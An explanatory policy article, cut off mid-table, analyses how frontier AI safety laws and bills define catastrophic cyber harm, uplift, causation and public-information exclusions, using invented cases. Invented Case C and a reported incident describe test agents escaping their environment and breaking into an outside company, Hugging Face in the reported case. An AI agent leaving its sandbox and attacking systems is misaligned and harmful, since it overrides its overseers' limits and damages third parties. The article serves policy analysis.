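# Cyberattack Uplift as a Trigger for Frontier AI Regulation: How Safety Bills Define Covered Harms

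## What a covered-harm clause does, and which laws and bills contain one

Frontier AI regulation applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier models. They can write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields and, when connected to software tools, carry out long tasks as "agents". Most American laws and bills define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California enacted such a law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. A federal bill is before Congress, and the European Union regulates the same models under its AI Act.

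The American laws limit a developer's duties to a few extreme harms, which they list in a covered-harm clause. Statutes call these harms "critical harm" or "catastrophic risk". Almost every list includes large cyberattacks, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and a model's escape from human control.

Many of the listed harms involve misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do damage, for example by having a chatbot write malicious code. In a malfunction, by contrast, the model does damage that nobody asked for. Criminals broke into computers long before chatbots existed, so the danger from misuse depends on what the model adds. Researchers call this uplift, meaning the increase in an attacker's chance of success, speed or scale compared with what the same attacker could achieve using search engines, existing hacking tools or older models.

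### Why the duties attach to named harms

A frontier model has many uses, so legislators cannot identify its dangers from a single purpose. A model that can find software flaws, for example, can help a hospital's security staff or a gang attacking the hospital. A duty to prevent every harm would include defamation, fraud and bad medical advice, much of which other laws already cover, and a developer would struggle to know when it had done enough.

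The California legislature gave its reasons in the findings that open Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces them in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Legislators wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems, including AI-enabled hacking, while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and left that to later legislation.

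In its July 2025 analysis of the bill, California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) also considered how uncertain the evidence was, quoting the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the report, precautions based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities jump. A clause limited to mass casualties and very large losses is one way to handle this dilemma, because the legislature acts early only where delay could do the most harm.

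According to a later analysis from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), by September 2025 legislators had also changed the text to meet opponents' concerns, dropping independent audits, folding a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and adding exemptions. The clause therefore partly reflects what opponents would accept, and not every limit in it is a finding about where danger begins. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a similar pattern across the states, where the heaviest proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. It puts the EU at the other end of the range, with a list that extends to disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

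Even the inclusion of cyberattacks among covered harms is not quite settled. In September 2026, according to Semafor, Senator Ted Cruz described a bill he was preparing with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" and did not mention cyberattacks.

### The parts of the clause

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is a convenient specimen, because Illinois copied it and New York adopted nearly the same words. It has five working parts:

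- the model's contribution, meaning how much the model must add to the harm (it must "materially contribute");
- the kind of conduct, such as help with a CBRN weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight;
- the size of the harm, in deaths and serious injuries or in dollars of damage;
- the likelihood, meaning how real the prospect of harm must be (the risk must be "foreseeable and material");
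- the exclusions, which remove some risks that would otherwise count, such as those from information already public in substantially similar form.

An attack must meet all of these conditions to be covered. An attack that causes enormous losses can still fall outside the clause because the model supplied only what the attacker could have read on a public website. A legislator can therefore narrow the law a good deal by changing just one condition, and two bills with the same dollar figure may cover quite different attacks.

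Laws and bills also differ in where they include the likelihood of harm. SB 53 puts it in the definition of the covered risk. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, defined "critical harm" as an event and put the likelihood in developers' duties. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling such a harm.

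### Coverage triggers and action triggers

A covered-harm clause is a definition that takes effect only through the provisions that use it. Those provisions depend on two separate tests.

The coverage trigger decides which models or developers a law applies to. SB 53 bases its trigger on computing power, with a revenue test for the heavier duties, and doesn't require anyone to show that a particular model is dangerous. A large developer that meets the test must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The covered-harm clause defines the risks to which these duties apply, so the framework need not include a risk outside the clause.

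The action trigger is the finding that obliges a developer or a government to act, such as by reporting an incident or by withholding or suspending a model. In SB 53 the main trigger is a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The developer must report the incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. No finding under SB 53 blocks a release by itself. A developer must keep any promise in its framework to withhold a dangerous model, but it sets the terms of that promise itself.

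Other texts have stronger action triggers. SB 1047 would have barred release outright. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The bill would also connect the two tests by letting a Commerce official raise the computing and spending thresholds, with the aim of covering only the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

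A duty to publish can work with a rough definition of cyber harm, because the developer explains its own thresholds and outsiders can criticize them. An order to take a model off the market requires much stronger evidence of what the model adds to an attack, because wrongly removing a model and wrongly leaving it available are both harmful.

### The texts and their status

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came first, in October 2023, and required developers to report on the largest training runs. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), has no covered-harm clause in the sense used above. Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers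 may then give the government early access, and the order says it creates no mandatory licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government has not relied only on the voluntary program.

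New York's RAISE Act has two versions. The legislature passed the original in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which she signed into law as an amendment on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment aligned key definitions with California's but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

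Illinois's SB 315 also became law when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), and it is now Public Act 104-0538. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and to have the framework and an annual independent audit from January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, while the law firm Wiley Rein saw New York's as one more distinct state standard. Both views are partly right, because the laws define covered harm similarly but set different deadlines and audit rules.

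The last American text in the table is a private draft that Politico published on October 16, 2026, after Anthropic circulated it in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators would need no license and that the court would owe the department no deference. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices and that the text left out some of what Anthropic wanted (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft grew out of a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Quartz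 (2026) reported that the framework named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as one of four catastrophic risks.

| Text | Date | Status in December 2026 | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 30, 2023 | Rescinded January 20, 2025 | Report large training runs and safety test results to the federal government |
| California SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024; never law | Keep a safety protocol and a means of shutdown; do not release a model at unreasonable risk of critical harm |
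| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a framework and risk summaries; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | June 2025 | Signed December 2025; superseded by the amendment before taking effect | Keep a safety protocol; do not deploy a model at unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed March 27, 2026 | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework and risk summaries; report incidents within 72 hours |
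| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Law; most provisions take effect January 1, 2027, framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | Publish a framework; undergo annual audits; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2, 2026 | In force | None for developers; voluntary federal access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Pending in House committees | Publish a framework; undergo audits and, for the largest developers, licensed outside assessment; obey emergency orders |
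| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked October 16, 2026 | Draft; Anthropic has promised revisions | Admit outside evaluators, who must report imminent risks within 72 hours; obey court orders blocking a model |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act 2024; code July 2025 | Act in force, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; code voluntary | Assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure the model |

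The table leaves out a good deal of state activity. In September 2026, California enacted SB 813, on independent verification of frontier models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a post on the disclose.io blog, lists ten state frontier AI bills, including one in Michigan that extends to cyberattacks "assisted by" a model.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law by then. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, shows no action since the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. A member of the next Congress may introduce the same text again, but it will get a new number and start over in committee. The state laws and Executive Order 14409 do not expire with the Congress. If a later Congress passed the bill in its present form, the new law would displace much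 of what the three state laws require on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

### Three invented cases

Applying the clauses to the same facts makes small differences in wording easier to judge. In each case below, the model is a frontier model from a large developer, and nobody dies or is seriously injured.

In Case A, someone with no hacking experience finds ransomware on the public internet. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The person uses a chatbot to adapt the ransomware and then attacks a hospital group, which loses $400 million.

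In Case B, a criminal group directs an AI agent in attacks on 40 companies, and the agent carries out most of the work. Each company loses $30 million, for a total of $1.2 billion.

In Case C, a developer is testing an agent before release. The agent leaves its test environment and breaks into an outside company that nobody at the developer had chosen as a target. The company loses $5 million.

Case C has a recent parallel. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a swarm of 700 agents got into Hugging Face's secure systems. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September Senator Josh Hawley was planning a Senate investigation and had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's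 response.

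## How much the model must add: uplift, causation and public information

The person in Case A had the ransomware before opening the chatbot. To decide whether the chatbot made a difference, an investigator would have to estimate what the same person could have done without it. Uplift is that difference, and a subtraction expresses it:

uplift = P(harm with the model) − P(harm without the model)

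P stands for probability, and the last term is the baseline. Where attacks differ in size, a better measure is expected harm, which is the probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do if it did. Uplift is again the figure with the model minus the figure without it. If a model doubles the damage from each successful attack without changing the probability of success, expected harm doubles even though the probability measure shows no uplift.

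### How the answer changes with the baseline

"Without the model" can describe several situations. Suppose the attacker in Case A has a 10% chance of success with the new chatbot. A successful attack costs the hospital group $400 million, so the expected harm with the chatbot is $40 million. The table compares this with five invented baselines. One is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

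| What the attacker would otherwise use | Chance of success without the new chatbot | Absolute uplift | Chance with the chatbot, as a multiple of the baseline | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 1% | 9 points | 10 | $36 million |
| Existing hacking tools | 4% | 6 points | 2.5 | $24 million |
| Last year's model | 7% | 3 points | 1.4 | $12 million |
| Open-weight model | 8% | 2 points | 1.25 | $8 million |
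| Hired expert | 20% | −10 points | 0.5 | −$40 million |

A regulator who compared the chatbot with the search engine would conclude that it had made the attack ten times as likely, while one who compared it with the open-weight model would find an increase of 25 percent. Both calculations are correct, and a statute that names no baseline would let either regulator treat their figure as the uplift.

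The negative figures for the hired expert mean only that this attacker would have done better to hire one. Most people with no hacking experience cannot find a criminal specialist or cannot pay one, so their realistic baseline is a free tool or another model. A well-funded gang may already employ specialists, in which case a model mainly helps it work faster or attack more targets at once. The realistic baseline is whatever a given attacker would have used without the model, so the same model can give different attackers different amounts of uplift.

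The baseline for measuring uplift can also shift as models improve. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with a search engine, and three yearly models raise it to 4%, 7% and 10%. A regulator that compares each model with the one before, and acts only on increases of at least five points, would never act, although the chance of success has risen tenfold. Comparing every model with the search engine avoids this but is less realistic. After a few years hardly anyone attacks with a search engine alone, so the regulator would be attributing to the newest model help that attackers already had.

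### Novices and experts

The table gives absolute uplift, in percentage points, and relative uplift, as a multiple. Which of two dangers ranks higher can depend on the measure used. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and an expert's from 40% to 50%. Relative uplift is greater for the novice (10 times versus 1.25 times), but absolute uplift is greater for the expert (10 points versus 0.9).

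The added harm also depends on the number of attackers and the damage each one causes. With 10,000 novices and 100 experts, the model leads to 90 more successful attacks by novices and 10 more by experts. If a novice's success costs $1 million on average and an expert's costs $100 million, the added expected harm is $90 million from novices and $1 billion from experts. Covered-harm clauses concern very large losses, so help to experts may matter more under them than a count of incidents would suggest. A model that enabled novices to do an expert's work could make novices the larger source of added harm, because there are so many more of them. Estimating these probabilities for real attackers requires trials with people or evidence from real attacks.

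The subtraction leaves out defenders, who may use the same model to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. The FRONTIER Act counts these benefits separately. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, risk mitigation is acceptable when it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could therefore give attackers considerable uplift and still meet this standard if its benefits were large enough.

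### SB 1047's first test: "significantly more difficult"

SB 1047 began with something close to an uplift test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March version of the bill defined a "hazardous capability" as one that people could use to enable a listed harm, if that harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks.

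The baseline was a world without any covered model. A developer could not defend its model by pointing to a rival's equally capable one, because the baseline excluded both. It could still point to search engines, hacking tools, hired help and smaller models. The bill gave no figure for what counted as significant, so anyone applying the test would have had to show how hard the attack would have been without a covered model and how much easier the model made it, and then argue that the difference was significant.

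Developers had to do much of this work. To escape the heavier duties, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" before training that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for later modification. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data). The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer would need to test a trained model to make the determination but could not train the model until it had made it. That overstated the problem, because a developer could still train without the determination if it followed safeguards. But the Chamber was right that it is hard to forecast the uplift of a model that does not yet exist.

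In June 2024 legislators removed the test for a different reason. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The committee observed that, under the test, the bill might not have covered the robot because its creator could just as easily have carried out the attack with a knife.

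The example shows a fault in the wording, not in the idea of uplift. "More difficult to cause" assumes that someone is trying to cause the harm, and nobody wanted the robot to stab anyone. Comparing the probability of harm with and without the robot works well enough here. There would have been no stabbings without the robot, so it accounts for all of the risk. Difficulty is a reasonable measure for misuse, where a person is looking for a way to reach a goal, but a poor one for malfunctions such as Case C.

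### "Materially enabled" and "materially contribute"

After the June amendments, the bill referred to harms "caused or enabled" by a model, with no qualifier. Almost any tool used in an attack, including the attacker's laptop, enables it to some degree. In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the phrase to "caused or materially enabled", and that wording stayed in the final text.

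The bill did not define "materially". Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the phrase in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that if a criminal modified a safe model to make it dangerous, but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and access to the developer's model did not help, then ordinary tort law (under which injured people sue for compensation) would not treat the developer as having caused or materially enabled the harm. On this reading, the test still compares the model with the attacker's alternatives. A regulator would have to show that the model gave real help and be ready to answer evidence that the attacker had an equally easy route. However, this is a sponsor's interpretation, and a court would have started from the words of the statute.

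SB 53 uses a different verb, "contribute." In Counsel Stack's copy of the codified text, the risk must be that something a developer does with a frontier model, such as developing or deploying it, "will materially contribute" to the deaths or losses. The Illinois text, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all repeat the phrase, and none of these texts defines it.

To enable something usually means to make it possible, while to contribute means to supply a part of it, perhaps one of many, so "materially contribute" is probably the easier standard to meet. A model can also contribute materially to an attack without providing any uplift. Suppose an attacker has two chatbots open, either of which could write the necessary code, and happens to use one of them. That chatbot provides no uplift, because the other would have written the code instead, but in ordinary English it contributed a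 great deal by writing it.

The usual legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This gives an odd result when two causes are each sufficient, because each defendant can argue that the other would have caused the harm anyway. Courts often use a "substantial factor" test in such cases. The statutes leave room to read "materially contribute" either way. If a court read it like the substantial factor test, a regulator would have to show what the model did and that the help was more than trivial. If the court read it as requiring a but-for comparison, the regulator would also need evidence about what else the attacker could have used, which would bring back the problem of choosing a baseline.

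A regulator using SB 53's definition must prove that the model did one of the listed things in the incident and that the developer's activity contributed to the damage. If that activity was deploying the model, the second point follows fairly easily from the first. Before an attack, both points are forecasts, because the definition concerns a risk that the developer's activity "will" contribute. After an attack, the developer's logs may record what the model supplied, but not what the attacker would have done without it.

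### New York's rule on an intervening person

New York's legislature dealt with the attacker's own part in the harm more explicitly. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE text that passed that June, a critical harm was one "caused or materially enabled" by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The definition then added a rule for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", meaning a person whose own act comes between the developer's conduct and the damage. Such harm would count as a result of the developer's activities only if three conditions held:

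- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

"Probable consequence" is a hard standard to meet. A developer may foresee that someone will try to use its model for hacking and still dispute that a billion-dollar attack was the probable result of releasing it. The condition on prevention also requires evidence that a safeguard was available, would have worked and was reasonable to expect. If the attacker had split a large task into requests that each looked innocent, the developer could argue that no reasonable filter would have caught them.

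The rule was part of the definition of critical harm, so it would have had a wider effect than the legal defense that the law firm Baker McKenzie described. A developer's duties before release depended on the same definition, including the duty not to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could therefore have left out of its planning any misuse it could not reasonably have prevented.

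The rule would have made little difference for cyberattacks. Outside CBRN weapons, the June text covered only conduct with "no meaningful human intervention", which already excluded most attacks by people using chatbots. The rule might have mattered when a person started an agent and then left it alone.

As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such rule, and "materially contribute" is its only test of causation. A developer may still assert that another person, entity or factor is responsible for the harm, as it could under the June text, but the act no longer specifies how courts and developers should weigh that assertion.

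### Excluding what is already public

A model that only repeats public information adds little to anyone's abilities. Legislators have tried to account for this without requiring anyone to measure uplift, by excluding risks from such information. The wording of this exclusion has changed several times.

| Text | Information that the exclusion covers | Sources that do not count as public |
|---|---|---|
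| SB 1047, June 2024 | "otherwise publicly accessible" | None named |
| SB 1047, final text | "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | Covered models and their derivatives |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No exclusion | – |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" | Foundation models |
| FRONTIER Act | As in SB 53; in addition, help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available" | Foundation models, for the exclusion; none named, for help with a weapon |

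The exclusion replaced the phrase "significantly more difficult" in SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded at the time that the exclusion was "imperfect". In the committee's view, it gave advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not address online information written by another advanced AI. If somebody had posted a chatbot's instructions for an attack on a forum, the exclusion would have applied to every later model that repeated them.

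The August amendments responded to this by not counting covered models as sources, and they added the phrase "ordinary person". According to Calvin, the aim was to exclude only information that people without highly specialized skills could obtain. His example was an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers. Each paper might be public, but an ordinary person could not find them all and use them to make a weapon, so the exclusion would not cover a model that did so.

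The ordinary-person standard fits hacking awkwardly. A reader commenting on *Guide to SB 1047* called it a low bar, since an ordinary person is not good at writing viruses. The reader feared that the bill would in effect outlaw any competent coding model whose safeguards users could bypass, because so much existing software is insecure. That fear is too pessimistic given the bill's other conditions, which include $500 million of damage and an unreasonable risk. But the reader was right that the two fields differ, because much routine computer security work is beyond an ordinary person yet well within the reach of tens of thousands of professionals.

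SB 53's exclusion for public information depends on whether the public material is "substantially similar" to what the model produced, not on whether an ordinary person could have found or understood it. The exclusion probably covers a chatbot that reproduces a specialist's published article, even if only specialists read such articles. It may not cover one that combines twenty articles into a working plan, because no single public source contains the whole plan. Legislators added this exclusion, along with other exemptions, to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

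The FRONTIER Act contains the same exclusion and adds a test of public availability. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, whereas the federal bill covers assistance that is "not publicly available" and includes cyber weapons. The federal test therefore depends on whether the public can already get the help, rather than on how good the help is. An excellent explanation taken from a standard textbook would meet California's test but fail the federal one. An unpublished password that takes no skill to use might meet only the federal test.

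### Sources "other than a foundation model"

Under SB 53, information counts as public only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is any model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The definition has no compute threshold, so it includes small open-weight models. SB 1047 excluded only covered models and their derivatives as sources. A developer could therefore have cited a small, freely downloadable model as a public source of the same instructions under SB 1047, but cannot do so under SB 53.

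Disregarding all foundation models keeps the comparison fixed at what a person could learn from sources such as websites and books. If a model's output counted as public information, then once one developer released an open-weight model that explains how to carry out a certain attack, every other developer could supply the same explanation without having to treat it as a catastrophic risk. The least careful developer would then set the standard for the rest.

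The drawback is that the legal baseline grows less like the tools attackers actually have. In the table of baselines, the new chatbot adds nine points over a search engine and two over an open-weight model. If attackers already have the open-weight model, withholding the chatbot prevents at most the harm that those two points represent. A developer could then spend heavily to block help that attackers can get elsewhere, while honest users meet more refusals. The argument for accepting this drawback is strongest where a model's output is new and few people have noticed it. It weakens once an open-weight model that gives the same help has been widely used for a year or two.

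One way for developers to bring open-weight models back into the comparison is through the requirement of material contribution, which SB 53 does not limit to any particular baseline. A developer could accept that the exclusion does not apply but argue that its model contributed nothing material, because an open-weight model would have served the attacker just as well. A regulator could answer that this makes the words "other than a foundation model" pointless. The developer would reply that the exclusion is a safe harbor, and that failing to qualify for it does not prove a contribution.

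The other is specific to the FRONTIER Act, whose clause on help with weapons has no equivalent of "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore argue that help from a freely downloadable model is "publicly available" in the ordinary sense. The sponsors may not have intended this, but if courts agreed, a single open-weight release could remove a category of help from the weapons clause for every developer.

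SB 53 does not specify whether a web page counts as an independent source if a foundation model wrote it and a person published it. It might count, because a website is not itself a foundation model. SB 53 therefore only partly closes the gap that the committee noticed in 2024.

### Whether the test suits hacking

Much of what attackers know is public. Security researchers publish attack methods so that defenders can prepare, companies announce flaws when they release fixes, and anyone can download tools built for authorized testing. But a model that finds a new flaw has produced information that was not public in any form. The people who run the software do not know the flaw exists until somebody reports or exploits it.

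A public-information test sensibly excludes a chatbot's explanation of a well-known technique and covers a flaw that the chatbot discovered. Most of the useful help lies between these extremes. A model may use a public notice about a flaw to write working exploit code, adapt an old program to a particular victim's network, or try hundreds of known techniques until one succeeds. In each case the materials are public, and the model supplies the labor and judgment needed to put them together. Whether the result is "substantially similar" to something public depends on how finely one compares, and lawyers for each side will argue for the comparison that favors their client.

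Information can also become public within days. If a model finds an unknown software flaw on Monday, the software's maker may publish it with a patch by Friday. Many organizations take weeks to install patches, so attackers can still use the flaw after it becomes public. An exclusion for public information would protect a chatbot that explained the flaw on Saturday, when thousands of systems were still exposed.

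Moreover, the exclusions apply to information, not to an agent's actions. If an agent breaks into a network using published methods, the damage comes from what it did, so the exclusion doesn't apply. The exclusion therefore has little effect on cyberattacks under SB 53, which covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It would have mattered more under SB 1047, which covered a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure, and it would matter under the FRONTIER Act's clause on cyber weapons. For hacking, a better test might compare the time, skill and money that an attack takes with and without the model, but this would require measuring uplift, which the exclusion was meant to make unnecessary.

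### Whether the duty belongs to the user

All of these tests assume that a developer should answer in some way for what other people do with its model. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, disputed this in a letter on SB 1047, arguing that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm" (quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). Some premises of its argument are stronger than others.

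A frontier model is a general-purpose tool that can write school essays and repair software, and the coalition complained that the bill regulated the technology rather than its high-risk applications. Laptop manufacturers, by comparison, don't have to publish plans to prevent bank fraud. Supporters can reply that the clauses cover only a few extreme harms and the largest models. A company that runs its model as an online service also differs from a laptop manufacturer because it handles each request and can refuse it. This second reply doesn't work for an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer.

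Another premise is that the attacker's free choice makes the attacker the true cause. Criminal law mostly works this way, but negligence law is less strict. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its list of existing law. Another person's crime doesn't always end that responsibility, particularly when the crime was easy to foresee. New York's rule on intervening actors was an attempt to define when a crime should end it.

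The Chamber also argued that a developer could not foresee, let alone block, every conceivable harmful use. The AI Alliance, an industry group, made a similar argument about the RAISE Act in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, and warned that developers might withhold advanced models from New York. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agrees that nobody could guarantee the safety of every possible use, but says opponents of SB 1047 falsely claimed that the bill required such a guarantee. By August the bill's standard was "reasonable care". The Chamber's argument is weaker on foresight than on blocking, because developers test their models for hacking ability and can hardly call hacking unforeseeable. Blocking it is harder, because a request to find flaws in software looks the same whether it comes from the software's owner or a thief.

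Open-weight developers have a stronger version of this complaint, since they lose control of a model once others have downloaded it. California's legislators accepted part of the complaint when they limited SB 1047's shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the idea that a developer's responsibility should end as soon as somebody else fine-tunes the model. He thought that would be very close to having no rules for open models, because their safety precautions are trivial to undo. He is right about that, but an open-weight developer may still have no good way to comply except by withholding a dangerous model, which people who value open models will see as a drawback of the rule.

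Finally, the objection depends on pursuit of the attacker being enough, as it may be for ordinary crimes. But an attacker who causes a billion dollars of damage can rarely pay for it, and may be anonymous or live in a country that does not extradite. Punishment also comes after the damage, while a developer can add safeguards before release.

The force of the objection depends on the duty a law imposes. It is strongest against laws that make a developer pay for an attack or forbid it to release a model, since either may punish the developer for a stranger's decision. It is much weaker against SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risk but leaves liability for the attack itself to other law. California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's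 *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

### Case A

The hospital group in Case A lost $400 million, which is below the threshold in all of these texts. If the loss had been large enough, the outcome would depend on what "adapt" meant.

If the chatbot only explained the instructions that came with the ransomware, it added convenience. The attack would not have been significantly more difficult without it, a court would be unlikely to find a material contribution, and the explanation was public in a similar form. If the chatbot rewrote the program so that the hospitals' security software no longer recognized it, the tests give different results. A person with no hacking experience could not have done that alone, so compared with a search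 engine the help was decisive. Under SB 1047's first test, the developer could have replied that a smaller open-weight model, outside the definition of a covered model, would have rewritten the program just as well. Under the bill's final text, the smaller model would have mattered to whether the chatbot "materially enabled" the attack, at least on Calvin's reading, and also to the exclusion for public information, if an ordinary person could have obtained the same code from it.

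Under SB 53, the developer could not use the open-weight model to claim the exclusion for public information, and could raise that model's availability, if at all, only under "materially contribute". The regulator would have the stronger argument on contribution, because the rewritten code was not public and the chatbot plainly supplied it. Case A would still fall outside SB 53 because a person chose the target and ran the attack. The FRONTIER Act might cover it through the clause on cyber weapons, but the developer would argue that the assistance was publicly available because a free model offers the same help to everyone.

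## What counts as a cyberattack: human-directed and autonomous attacks

Case A falls outside SB 53 because the law covers only autonomous attacks, which a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. In a human-directed attack, people choose the targets and make the main decisions, and a model helps or carries out some steps. A law limited to autonomous attacks therefore leaves out much of what criminals and spies do with AI.

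### What each text covers

The earliest federal text, Executive Order 14110, addressed models that could help attackers carry out powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, whether or not a person was in charge.

SB 1047 covered both human-directed and autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure. In AGORA's copy of the final text, the damage had to result from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" such attacks. The word "precise" would have excluded general advice about how hackers work. Working attack code would probably have counted, since a program is a set of precise instructions, although legislators may have been thinking of instructions to a person. For other targets, the bill had a separate clause on crimes a model commits with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and a catch-all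 for other grave harms of comparable severity.

SB 53 dropped the infrastructure condition and added a stricter one about human oversight. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the model must be acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This excludes human-directed attacks, even on the power grid, but an autonomous attack on a retail chain can count if it does enough damage. Illinois and New York adopted the same approach. New York's earlier text from June 2025 did not name cyberattacks and covered them only as crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention.

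The FRONTIER Act keeps the clause on autonomous attacks. It also covers some human-directed attacks, because its clause on non-public help with developing or releasing CBRN weapons applies to cyber weapons too. The U.S. House text omits "supervision" from the clause on autonomous attacks, which probably changes little because "oversight" means nearly the same thing.

An earlier federal bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. A bill that names cyber as a field of risk doesn't need a rule about whether a human or the AI directs the attack, because the field includes both expert help for human attackers and autonomous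 attacks. But it gives developers less guidance about which kinds of hacking matter.

| Text | Attack that a person directs with a model's help | Attack that a model carries out alone |
|---|---|---|
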